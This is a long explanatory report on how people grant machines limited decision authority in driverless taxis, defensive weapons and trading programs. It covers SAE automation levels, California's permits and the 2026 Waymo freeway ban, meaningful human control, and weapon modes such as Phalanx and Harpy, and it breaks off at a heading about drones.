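# Limited decision authority for machines in driving, military targeting and financial trading

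## What it means to let a machine decide within limits

Bounded authority is permission for a machine to decide and act without case-by-case human approval, within limits that people set in advance. Driverless taxis, some naval guns and most of the programs that trade on stock exchanges work this way. The three fields have different aims and laws, but people in each must decide what the machine may do alone, who watches it, how to stop it, and who is responsible if it does harm. A routine decision from each field illustrates how people divide authority with the machine.

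A driverless taxi waits at a junction to turn across oncoming traffic. Its cameras, radar and, in most designs, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) detect the position and speed of nearby objects. The software predicts where each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian will go next, then picks a gap, a path and a speed, or waits. An oncoming car 70 metres away and travelling at 50 kilometres an hour arrives in about five seconds, and the software has to revise its choice many times before then. Nobody approves the turn, but the passenger chose the destination, the company chose where, how fast and in what weather the car may drive, public authorities wrote the traffic rules, and engineers decided how cautious the car should be when choosing a gap.

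In January 2024, the Houthis, the Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen, fired a missile that got within a nautical mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down (Navy Times, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). Phalanx has its own search and engagement radars, as well as optical and infrared cameras (The War Zone, *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*). By itself, the gun can detect a target, evaluate it, track it, fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute at it and judge whether the fire has destroyed it (U.S. Navy fact file, *MK 15*, 2021). Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, put the missile about 1.6 kilometres away and the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, which leaves roughly five seconds before impact. People decided beforehand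 where the ship would sail, when the gun would be live, and which radar tracks would count as threats.

In the third case, a trading firm's program offers to buy a share at 49.99 and to sell it at 50.01, and earns the firm the two-cent difference when both offers are accepted. The program reads the exchange's data feed, the prices of related securities and the firm's current holdings. If a related index future drops, it cancels both offers and posts 49.97 and 49.99 instead, or posts nothing. The fastest firms do this in millionths of a second, because faster traders will accept any offer left at the old price. A person needs about a fifth of a second just to react to a light. Staff at the firm chose the securities, the largest order, the largest holding and the loss at which the program must stop.

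### Between advice and a free hand

Bounded authority differs from advice, in which the machine recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. Phalanx can work either way. In manual mode, its computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer carries out every step from search to kill without needing an operator to act. Neither Navy Times nor The War Zone reported which mode the Gravely's crew had selected. Israel's Iron Dome missile defence also gives advice. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) explains that it estimates where an incoming missile will land and may suggest letting it fall if nothing worth protecting is there.

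A trading program set up to make money in any market, with any amount of the firm's capital, would have open-ended authority. The difference between limited and open-ended authority is one of degree, because some limits rule out much less than others. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that an autonomous weapon, once deployed, can apply force for a period without direct human approval. That period might be ten minutes on open sea or a week over a province. Both are limits, but the second weapon will meet far more situations that nobody foresaw. Older defensive weapons had tighter limits. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* describes them as often fixed in place, close to their operators and restricted to set types of target.

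This report uses "autonomous weapon system" to mean a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A UN expert group adopted a similar but more qualified wording in September 2026, and *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines that wording. The report uses "algorithmic trading" to mean trading in which a program decides the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human involvement.

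### In, on and out of the loop

The common shorthand for human involvement dates to at least 1965, when a review of artificial intelligence for NASA divided control systems into those with "a human in the loop" and those without (DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). In 2012 Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into three classes that also apply to other fields. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene. With humans out of the loop, no person can intervene in time.

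DiNapoli, a lawyer in the US Army, wants the Department of Defense to drop these labels, partly because the answer depends on which process the loop is drawn around. Adaptive cruise control, for example, manages a car's speed and its distance from the car in front. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, because the driver steers and decides when to switch the feature on. If the process is keeping a distance, the same driver only monitors it and is on the loop. Officials have similar trouble with the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force wants its pilots to direct in combat, somewhat as a coach calls plays. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop, although such a pilot could seem to be on it.

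His other complaints, which matter more for bounded authority, are that the labels set no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement and draw attention away from the people who shaped the machine's behaviour earlier on. Most plainly, the labels don't specify how much time a person needs to intervene. American destroyers had shot down earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, The War Zone reported. If a missile is travelling at 1,100 kilometres an hour, an officer has about forty seconds to doubt the radar track and call a halt when it is eight miles away, and about five seconds when it is one mile away, but is "on the loop" in both cases. A trader who supervises the quoting program is also on the loop in the sense that they can stop it before the day's losses mount, but they have no chance of catching any single quote.

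The information available to operators varies just as widely. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines 28 air defence systems, including well-known failures, and concludes that decades of automation have worn down human control over specific uses of force. A summary of its argument in the University of Hertfordshire's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems in 2050* describes the operators' role as "minimal but at the same time impossibly complex". Operators don't understand well enough how the system reaches its decisions or what is happening in the situation, and they lack time to think. Requiring them to approve each action doesn't solve the problem by itself, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias.

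Putting a person back into the decision can also make things worse. An essay in War on the Rocks gives the example of ship self-defence at superhuman speed, where a system with a human in the loop may perform worse than one without. That seems right for the last five seconds of a missile's flight, but it doesn't apply to the decision to switch the gun to automatic, which a commander may have hours to consider.

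### Who is driving: the six SAE levels

The scheme for road vehicles is more exact. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, splits driving into jobs and assigns each to the person or the system. The jobs are steering and managing speed, watching the road and responding to what happens there, and taking over when something fails or conditions change. Choosing where and when to travel falls outside the scheme. SAE International avoids the term "loop" and discourages loose use of the word "control", which has too many legal and technical meanings.

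| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person, on request | Limited |
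| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Any road and conditions a typical driver could manage |

Bounded authority over the whole task of driving begins at level 3. A level 2 car may steer, brake and accelerate all at once, but it cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to supervise it constantly. SAE International's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), tells drivers that they are still driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". The online guide *Driving Automation Definitions* gives this test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." From level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that does all of the driving under stated conditions.

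At level 3, the person does not have to watch the road but must respond when the system signals for help or when something obvious breaks, such as the suspension. At level 4, anyone on board is a passenger and has no such duty. If the car cannot go on, it must bring itself to a stable stop, for example on the shoulder. The chart's examples of level 4 include a local driverless taxi.

These levels state who is supposed to do what. The manufacturer assigns a level based on how it intends the system to work, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify that level. Under the standard, a person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a car with its level 3 system engaged is still the one who must take over. The levels make clear which process is meant, but like the loop labels, they assign a duty without showing that anyone can carry it out.

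### Meaningful human control

In weapons policy, that gap led to the phrase "meaningful human control", which Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, proposed in April 2013 in response to a doctrine note from the UK Ministry of Defence. The ministry had reasoned that a drone that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor was only a small technical step from one that fires based on its own sensor data. It thought the second kind would be entirely legal, provided the system properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots* (2013) that this law requires moral judgement. For example, expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and no formula determines when it becomes excessive.

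The group accepted that someone would always set some parameters for an autonomous weapon's mission, but held that this "alone is clearly not sufficient human control". It asked that, for every individual attack, planners and operators have adequate information about the target area, why an object was proposed as a target, the mission's objectives and the weapon's likely effects. It also asked that a human operator take a positive action to start each attack, and that those who assess the information and carry out the attack be accountable for the outcome.

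The word "individual" is important in Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". One attack may cover several objects, but in the group's view control stops being meaningful once a system carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about target and context. Ship-mounted anti-missile guns are hard to reconcile with this view. The case for their lawfulness, as the group reported it, rests on the operator's understanding of the sensor and control over where and for how long it runs, but British doctrine gave no guidance on how narrow the limits on place and time should be. The phrase "meaningful human control" later circulated without the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warned that people were using the phrase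 to mean control over weapons, over their critical functions or over attacks.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to say what meaningful human control requires of any machine, military or not. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Having a person in the loop satisfies neither requirement, since that person may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore extended the theory to cover machines through which people act, and derived two necessary conditions for such control.

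The first condition is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which knowing something depends on what a person would believe if the facts were different. Suppose a commander relies on a system to report whether children are present at a target. The system tracks that fact if it would report children when they were there and would not report them when they were absent. A system can score well on past cases without meeting this condition. One image classifier was very successful at telling wolves from huskies, but it relied on snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

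The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's conduct can be traced back to at least one person among those who design or use it. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. They need not be acting at the moment of harm. For example, a drunk driver who can no longer judge the road is responsible because they chose to drink earlier.

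Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied both conditions to automated driving. Tracking would require a car to follow all the traffic rules that society sets, and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but not one driver's own interpretation of them. Whether the taxi at the junction meets this condition depends on what it would do in other circumstances, such as if the oncoming vehicle were an ambulance or if someone stepped into the side street. A car that had learned to brake for people only near painted crossings might perform well for months and still fail the condition, because it would be responding to the paint. Designers can also meet the condition by changing the car's surroundings. A vehicle that cannot cope safely with pedestrians and cyclists may remain under meaningful control if it has a separate lane and never encounters them. Limits on where a machine may operate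 therefore matter morally, because they reduce the number of reasons to which it must respond.

For a driver assistance feature, tracing leads to the driver, who has to know what the feature cannot do and be able, in practice, to step in. The two philosophers therefore call for research on what drivers can really manage and, where it reveals gaps, for new training and licensing. When the driver's seat is empty, tracing has to lead to someone at the company or its suppliers who both knows the car's limits and accepts responsibility for dealing with them. If the knowledge and the responsibility are split between different people, tracing can fail without anyone noticing. For example, engineers might know that the car misjudges gaps in low sun but think the operations staff are responsible for keeping it off the road at those hours, while the operations staff accept that responsibility but believe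 the car can cope. The philosophers describe the same pattern between programmers and military commanders.

The conditions do not settle whose reasons count or how reliable a response must be. Meaningful control also does not make conduct right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, and is culpable for that reason. The account differs most from Article 36's in how closely a person must be involved in each action. Applied to driving, a rule that a person must start each individual action would forbid the taxi's unapproved turn. Tracking and tracing may allow the turn, because people can exercise control through earlier decisions about design, location and training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not think this excused the weapons of their day, which they judged unable to respond to the relevant reasons when left to initiate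 attacks in unstructured surroundings.

### What any such arrangement needs

The quoting program illustrates the five parts of bounded authority. It needs limits that rule something out, such as a maximum order size. It needs approval or supervision by people who have the time and information to do it properly. Nobody can approve each quote at trading speeds, so people supervise the program's behaviour over minutes instead. There must also be a way to stop it that leaves things in a tolerable state. A trading program can cancel its open orders, whereas a car in moving traffic first has to reach somewhere safe. The firm needs evidence, including test results from before the program went live and records of what it received and did afterwards. Finally, the person or firm that answers for the outcome must have understood the program well enough, and had enough authority over it, to have prevented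 the loss.

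## Where and when a driverless car may drive itself

The first limit on a driverless car is its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its automated driving system is designed to drive. The company that builds the system defines the domain, and in most places a public authority then decides whether to accept it and may narrow it later. California has done both with Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States.

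### How a company writes the domain

Early permits set narrow limits on where and when driverless cars could operate. Waymo (2018) announced that its first permit for driverless testing in California covered parts of Mountain View and four neighbouring towns, by day and night, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour, in fog and light rain. Three years later, Cruise, then part of General Motors, received a permit that limited its cars to 30 miles per hour, the hours between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and weather no worse than light rain and light fog, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

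Waymo's operating domain now excludes very little. In an August 2026 statement, Waymo (2026) listed freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits. Until November 2025, the company could operate only on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and in Los Angeles, mainly within the city limits. California's DMV then added the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

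A car has to detect when it is about to leave its domain, and some boundaries are much easier to detect than others. The software can check place, road type and speed limit against a stored map, and time of day against a clock, and the route planner never offers a route that crosses these boundaries. The system can detect bad weather by monitoring the quality of its own sensor data, because heavy rain and fog scatter lidar pulses and blur camera images. Staff can also hold cars back when the forecast is bad. Temporary conditions are the hardest to detect, because cones across a lane or an officer's raised hand are not on any map until somebody reports them, and the car may have only seconds to recognise them.

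Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must certify that its cars are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside the domain. It must also list the common conditions in which the cars cannot drive reliably, and explain how they identify weather bad enough to require a stop and how they react. If someone is in the driver's seat, the car may hand over the driving to that person. An empty car usually must reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop, preferably clear of moving traffic. It may drive on to a safer place first.

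This certificate is only as reliable as the car's perception. A car that fails to detect a row of cones will drive past them as if the road were open.

### California's permits, step by step

Two agencies share the decision. The DMV decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry paying passengers in it. The DMV finalised its current rules on 28 April 2026 and left the CPUC's requirements as they were, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech noted. The rules also admitted driverless trucks of more than 10,001 pounds for the first time, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). For a driverless taxi, the main steps are these:

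| Permit | Agency | Driver's seat | Main requirements | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Trained test driver | Trials in controlled conditions, $5 million of cover for claims, a safety case | No |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Empty | 50,000 miles of self-driving with a test driver, a link to remote staff, a plan for emergency services | No |
| Deployment | DMV | Empty | 50,000 miles of driverless testing, an updated safety case, a crash data recorder | Only with a CPUC permit |
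| Driverless passenger deployment | CPUC | Empty | DMV deployment permit, authority to operate as a carrier, a passenger safety plan | Yes |

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to test its cars away from the public first, in conditions that imitate each intended domain as closely as practicable. On the road, the test driver must watch the car and be able to take over immediately. Test drivers must complete the company's training and have no conviction for drink or drug driving in the previous ten years.

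Before removing the test driver, the company must report its test mileage, system failures and collisions. It must tell local authorities which roads it will use and when. Its remote staff must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and it must give police and fire crews instructions for approaching the car and moving it off the road. Members of the public may ride at this stage, but the company cannot charge them.

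The required 50,000 miles can expose a car that drives badly but reveal almost nothing about rare, severe crashes, because Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death. Most of the evidence must therefore come from the safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk of death or injury. It must cover hardware and software faults, cybersecurity, the safety of the AI, daily operations, and situations that the system handles badly even when nothing has broken. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review it. The rules set no maximum crash rate, so the department must judge what risk is unreasonable.

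A deployment permit does not expire, but the company must apply again before it adds a type of road, a new area, different hours or another vehicle model, removes a listed restriction, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Each such application requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles. The list does not include new software, so a company can change how its cars drive inside an approved domain without asking first. This lets it correct faults quickly, but the system on the road may differ a good deal from the one the DMV assessed.

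The CPUC runs a pilot programme for free rides and a deployment programme that lets companies charge (CPUC, *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*). CPUC approval, which follows the DMV's, can be slow. The DMV approved Waymo's larger area on 21 November 2025, and Waymo then sent the CPUC a revised passenger safety plan. The CPUC's decision letter came on 14 August 2026, nearly nine months after the DMV's approval (CPUC, 2026), and cleared Waymo to charge for driverless rides in 18 counties (Electrek, 2026).

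The DMV can also withdraw part of a company's authority by reducing the number of cars, limiting them to certain areas, road types, weather or hours, or requiring a person in the vehicle. It normally gives 30 days' notice. It can act at once if, for example, the company has misrepresented safety information, its driving system is under an open federal recall, or its cars pose an "imminent hazard". That term means a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep running until an investigation is complete. The company can demand a hearing within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

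Emergency services have a similar but smaller power. When they send a message naming an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and that month the company paused freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that the company issued a recall in June because cars had passed ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones. Such a recall is a formal defect report followed by a repair, which for a driving system usually means new software. Waymo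 returned to freeways in late July, after software updates and other changes.

The incursions continued. The federal recall report described at least eight between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Two incidents in early November led to the ban. Three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back the traffic behind them. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

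Sources disagree about the date of the Burlingame incident. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives 5 November, citing a spokesperson. Potter gives the same date and puts the Interstate 280 incident a day later. According to Wilkins's account of the recall report, Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, and three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. If this was the Burlingame incident and the later date is right, Waymo's latest correction had already failed when the DMV acted.

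On 11 November the DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, barring its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. They may still use other streets. The order became public on 17 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, a DMV spokesman said the imminent hazard was "recurring incursions" into zones where people and equipment were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

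Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and were largely isolated. But the DMV's finding concerned the likelihood of severe injury, and a road worker behind a line of cones has little other protection from a car at freeway speed. At least eight incursions in about five weeks are also hard to reconcile with Waymo's description of them as largely isolated. Waymo's favourable crash statistics don't resolve the matter either, because an average over all of its driving is a poor measure of the risk in one rare condition.

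The company also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

To have the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their domain. The DMV will review the corrections and keep the ban if it finds deficiencies remain. It has given no timetable.

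On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). In the second case, cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls cover all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Because an open recall of the driving system is a ground for immediate suspension in California, the DMV could suspend driverless operation beyond freeways.

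Freeways were inside Waymo's approved domain throughout, and the DMV's terms treat construction zones as part of that domain. Waymo could have excluded construction zones on paper, but its cars would still have had to recognise a closure to stay out of it. The DMV instead removed freeways, which a car can identify from its map. This much cruder limit keeps Waymo off thousands of miles of open freeway to protect a few closed stretches, but it doesn't depend on the cars' ability to recognise closures, which had failed. It was also milder than the DMV's treatment of Cruise in October 2023, when it suspended that company's driverless permits altogether.

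### Other ways of granting permission

The United States has no federal licence for a car to drive itself. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but largely do not regulate driving decisions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and require a recall. Federal regulators therefore act on driving behaviour mostly after something has gone wrong, as they did with Waymo's cars in construction zones.

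A vehicle needs prior permission if it departs from the equipment standards, some of which assume a human driver. Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA granted it an exemption to use up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. Even with the exemption, Zoox still needed state permits to charge for rides in California.

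Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Britain will require authorisation before a vehicle may drive itself. The Secretary of State may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally, without anyone on board monitoring it or the road, in the locations and circumstances that the authorisation specifies. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a vehicle with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator. The Secretary of State can later vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

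The Act also requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. The standard is not numerical, and the phrase alone doesn't settle whether being far better than careful people at avoiding rear-end collisions makes up for being worse at reading a police officer's gestures. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. It created a separate permit for passenger pilot schemes before then, which requires the consent of local taxi licensing authorities.

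Many other countries, including Japan and the members of the European Union, use type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle design before sale and other participating countries recognise the result. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers level 3 automated lane-keeping systems on motorway-type roads. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour, and amendments later raised the limit to 130 and allowed lane changes.

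A broader draft UN regulation would cover automated driving systems in general. Much like California's rules, it relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and monitoring after sale. A UN working party approved the text in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, for a vote scheduled for June. A parallel text is meant for countries outside the type approval system, such as the United States and China.

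China grants permission in small steps, at two levels of government. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the country's first two level 3 cars, each for named roads. One, from Changan, could drive itself at up to 50 kilometres per hour in congested traffic in Chongqing, and the other, from Arcfox, at up to 80 kilometres per hour in Beijing. Cities issue the permits for driverless taxis. Companies typically start with a safety driver in the driver's seat, move that person to another seat, then remove them from the car and finally charge fares, first in one district and later in others. A company may therefore hold different authority for the same vehicle in neighbouring cities.

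### How many cars drive themselves

In mid-November 2026, Waymo's 4,488 vehicles were giving more than half a million rides a week, even without freeways, and the company was aiming for one million by the end of the year. Sources differ on how many cities it serves. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, counted 15 cities, and Potter counted 15 metropolitan areas. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, cited the company for a figure of 13 operating areas, five of which had freeway service. Thirteen is the better figure because it is the only one credited to Waymo. The counts may differ only because the sources divide metropolitan areas differently.

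Baidu, the Chinese search company, is the nearest comparison. Baidu says its Apollo Go service reached 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025. Zoox, which is much smaller, offered its first paid rides in Las Vegas in the summer of 2026, while its rides in San Francisco remained free.

Tesla has carried passengers in Austin with nobody in the driver's seat since June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. Its "Robotaxi" service in the San Francisco Bay Area has a human driver, so California does not count its rides as driverless. Tesla operates there under a charter-party carrier permit, the kind a limousine company holds. Pat Tsen, a deputy executive director of the CPUC, said in March 2026 that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service". According to Electrek, the permit also means Tesla does not have to submit the safety reports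 and quarterly filings required of Waymo and Zoox.

### Tesla's driver assistance and the human driver

Tesla's consumer cars raise the same issue on a far larger scale. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake, change lanes and follow a route through a city, but Tesla classes it as level 2, so the person behind the wheel remains the legal driver. Tesla therefore needs no deployment permit and doesn't have to declare an operational design domain to the DMV. Waymo must design its cars to refuse roads outside their map, but Tesla owners can switch the system on in many places where nobody has shown that it works well. Tesla relies on the driver's attention, rather than a restricted domain, to keep the system safe.

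Tesla argues that it tells drivers to stay attentive, monitors whether they do, and offers a system that makes supervised driving safer. Critics reply that people learn to stop watching when a car handles almost everything, and that the product's name encourages them to. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports of traffic violations with the system engaged, including running red lights and entering the wrong lane.

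California restricts the terms carmakers may use to suggest that a car drives itself. In 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative judge agreed in December 2025 and recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV first gave Tesla time to change its marketing, and Tesla did so, avoiding the suspension in February 2026. Under rules adopted in April, a manufacturer that uses terms likely to make a reasonably prudent person believe a car is autonomous is treated as having advertised it as autonomous. Such advertising is unlawful unless the car qualifies and the manufacturer holds the right permit.

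SAE International classifies a driving system by the manufacturer's intention, but the definition in California's rules also covers what a vehicle is capable of. To decide whether a system reaches level 3, the DMV may rely on demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage. If the DMV concluded that Tesla's system did, the company would need a permit for it, regardless of the instructions in its manual.

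## What a weapon may attack without a further human decision

A car company specifies the conditions in which its cars may drive themselves. The people who field an autonomous weapon similarly restrict its use by class of target, area, duration, number of engagements and presence of civilians. Some of these limits, such as duration, are easy for a machine to check, just as a car can easily look up a speed limit on a stored map. Others, such as the presence of civilians, are hard for it to check, as a row of traffic cones is for a car to interpret.

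In practice, a class of target is defined by a sensor pattern, such as an object approaching above a certain speed, a radio signal typical of a certain radar, or an image that resembles a tank. The weapon treats anything that fits the pattern as a target. This works well when few other things fit. Hardly anything except a missile flies just above the sea towards a warship at close to the speed of sound. An army lorry is harder to distinguish because it looks much like a civilian one.

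A weapon can use satellite navigation and a clock to check that it is within its permitted area and time. Jamming can corrupt the satellite signal, but fuel still limits how far and how long the weapon flies, and ammunition limits the number of engagements. Avoiding harm to civilians is harder, because few weapons can recognise them. Commanders mostly rely on choosing a place and time where civilians are unlikely to be present, such as open sea or a stretch of front that residents have left, but civilians may enter the area while the weapon is operating.

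The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states adopt compulsory limits on what autonomous weapons may attack. It suggested confining these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to situations without civilians. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. By 4 September 2026, 76 states had backed negotiations on a text drafted at UN talks in Geneva, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

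A tight limit on one setting can partly make up for a loose limit on another. Three kinds of weapon combine the settings in very different ways:

| Setting | Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Harpy, a radar-seeking munition | Drone with a target lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of target | Fast objects approaching the ship | Radars whose signals match a stored list | One object that the pilot marked on a screen |
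| Area | Roughly a mile around the ship | A search zone that may lie far behind the front | The last stretch of the flight |
| Duration | As long as the crew leaves it on | Hours | Seconds |
| Engagements | Until the ammunition runs out | One | One |
| Civilians | Few at sea, though aircraft may pass | Depends on what surrounds the radar | Only those the pilot could see beforehand |

### Missile defences on ships and bases

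Governments argue least about defences against missiles. The crew of a Phalanx, a ship's anti-missile gun, chooses when to switch it to automatic and the range of target speeds it responds to. The gun then uses radar to determine whether an object is approaching, whether its speed is within that range and whether it could still hit the ship. It does not check whether the object is friendly. During an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American aircraft towing its practice target, though both crew members ejected safely. The gun's short reach limits such mistakes, as does its 1,550-round magazine, which lasts about 20 seconds at the full rate of fire.

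Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers, connects powerful radars to missiles that can hit aircraft many miles away, so its crews need a more careful definition of a threat. They write rules beforehand, which the US Navy calls doctrine statements. These can combine an object's speed, height and heading with its reply to an electronic identity request. In the most automatic mode, Auto-Special, Aegis fires at anything that meets the active rules without waiting for a person, while less automatic modes require a person to release the shot. A captain can therefore let the system fire at sea-skimming missiles by itself and keep the decision on everything else.

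The American land-based Patriot system classifies radar targets as ballistic missiles, aircraft or other objects, mainly by speed, height and path. Its crew can allow automatic fire against ballistic missiles, which leave little time to respond and resemble few other things, while approving each shot at an aircraft. This precaution works only if the system classifies the target correctly. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft after misclassifying them as missiles.

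The modes are public knowledge, but armed forces seldom disclose which one a crew used in combat. On 23 June 2025, Patriot crews defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it the largest single Patriot engagement in American history and said the crews had about two minutes to succeed or fail. He did not say whether people or software launched the interceptors.

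These weapons are relatively uncontroversial because they mostly destroy uncrewed objects, close to the people they protect. That argument is weaker when the same gun is used on land. A land version of Phalanx defended American bases in Iraq against rockets and mortar shells, sometimes firing over inhabited areas. It used shells that self-destruct in the air, because thousands of ordinary shells would have fallen on the people living below.

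### Munitions that search for radars

A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that waits over an area until it finds a target. The classic example is Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries. Before launch, operators program a search zone and a list of radar signals. Harpy flies to the zone, compares the signals it receives with the list and dives on a radar that matches. The operators don't need to know in advance which radar it will attack, or whether it will find one. Harpy could do this in the early 1990s, so it arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon long before the current debate, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

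The best argument for Harpy is that its targets can be identified by the signals they emit. An air defence radar must transmit to be useful, and its distinctive signal is unlike anything a family car emits. But the signal carries no information about what is next to the radar. An officer looking at a photograph might call off an attack because the radar stands beside a clinic, and Harpy cannot detect the clinic. Operators must make that judgement for the whole zone before launch, possibly hours before the strike, and without knowing where in the zone the munition will dive.

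Israel's exports of Harpy, including to China and India, are much better documented than the weapon's use in combat. In May 2025 India attacked air defence radars in Pakistan, and Pakistan's military claimed to have shot down 25 Harops. Harop is a later Israeli munition that also has a camera and a link through which an operator can pick a target or abandon the attack. It would therefore be unclear, even after a confirmed Harop strike on a radar, whether the weapon or a person had selected the target.

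### Drones that finish an attack without their pilot

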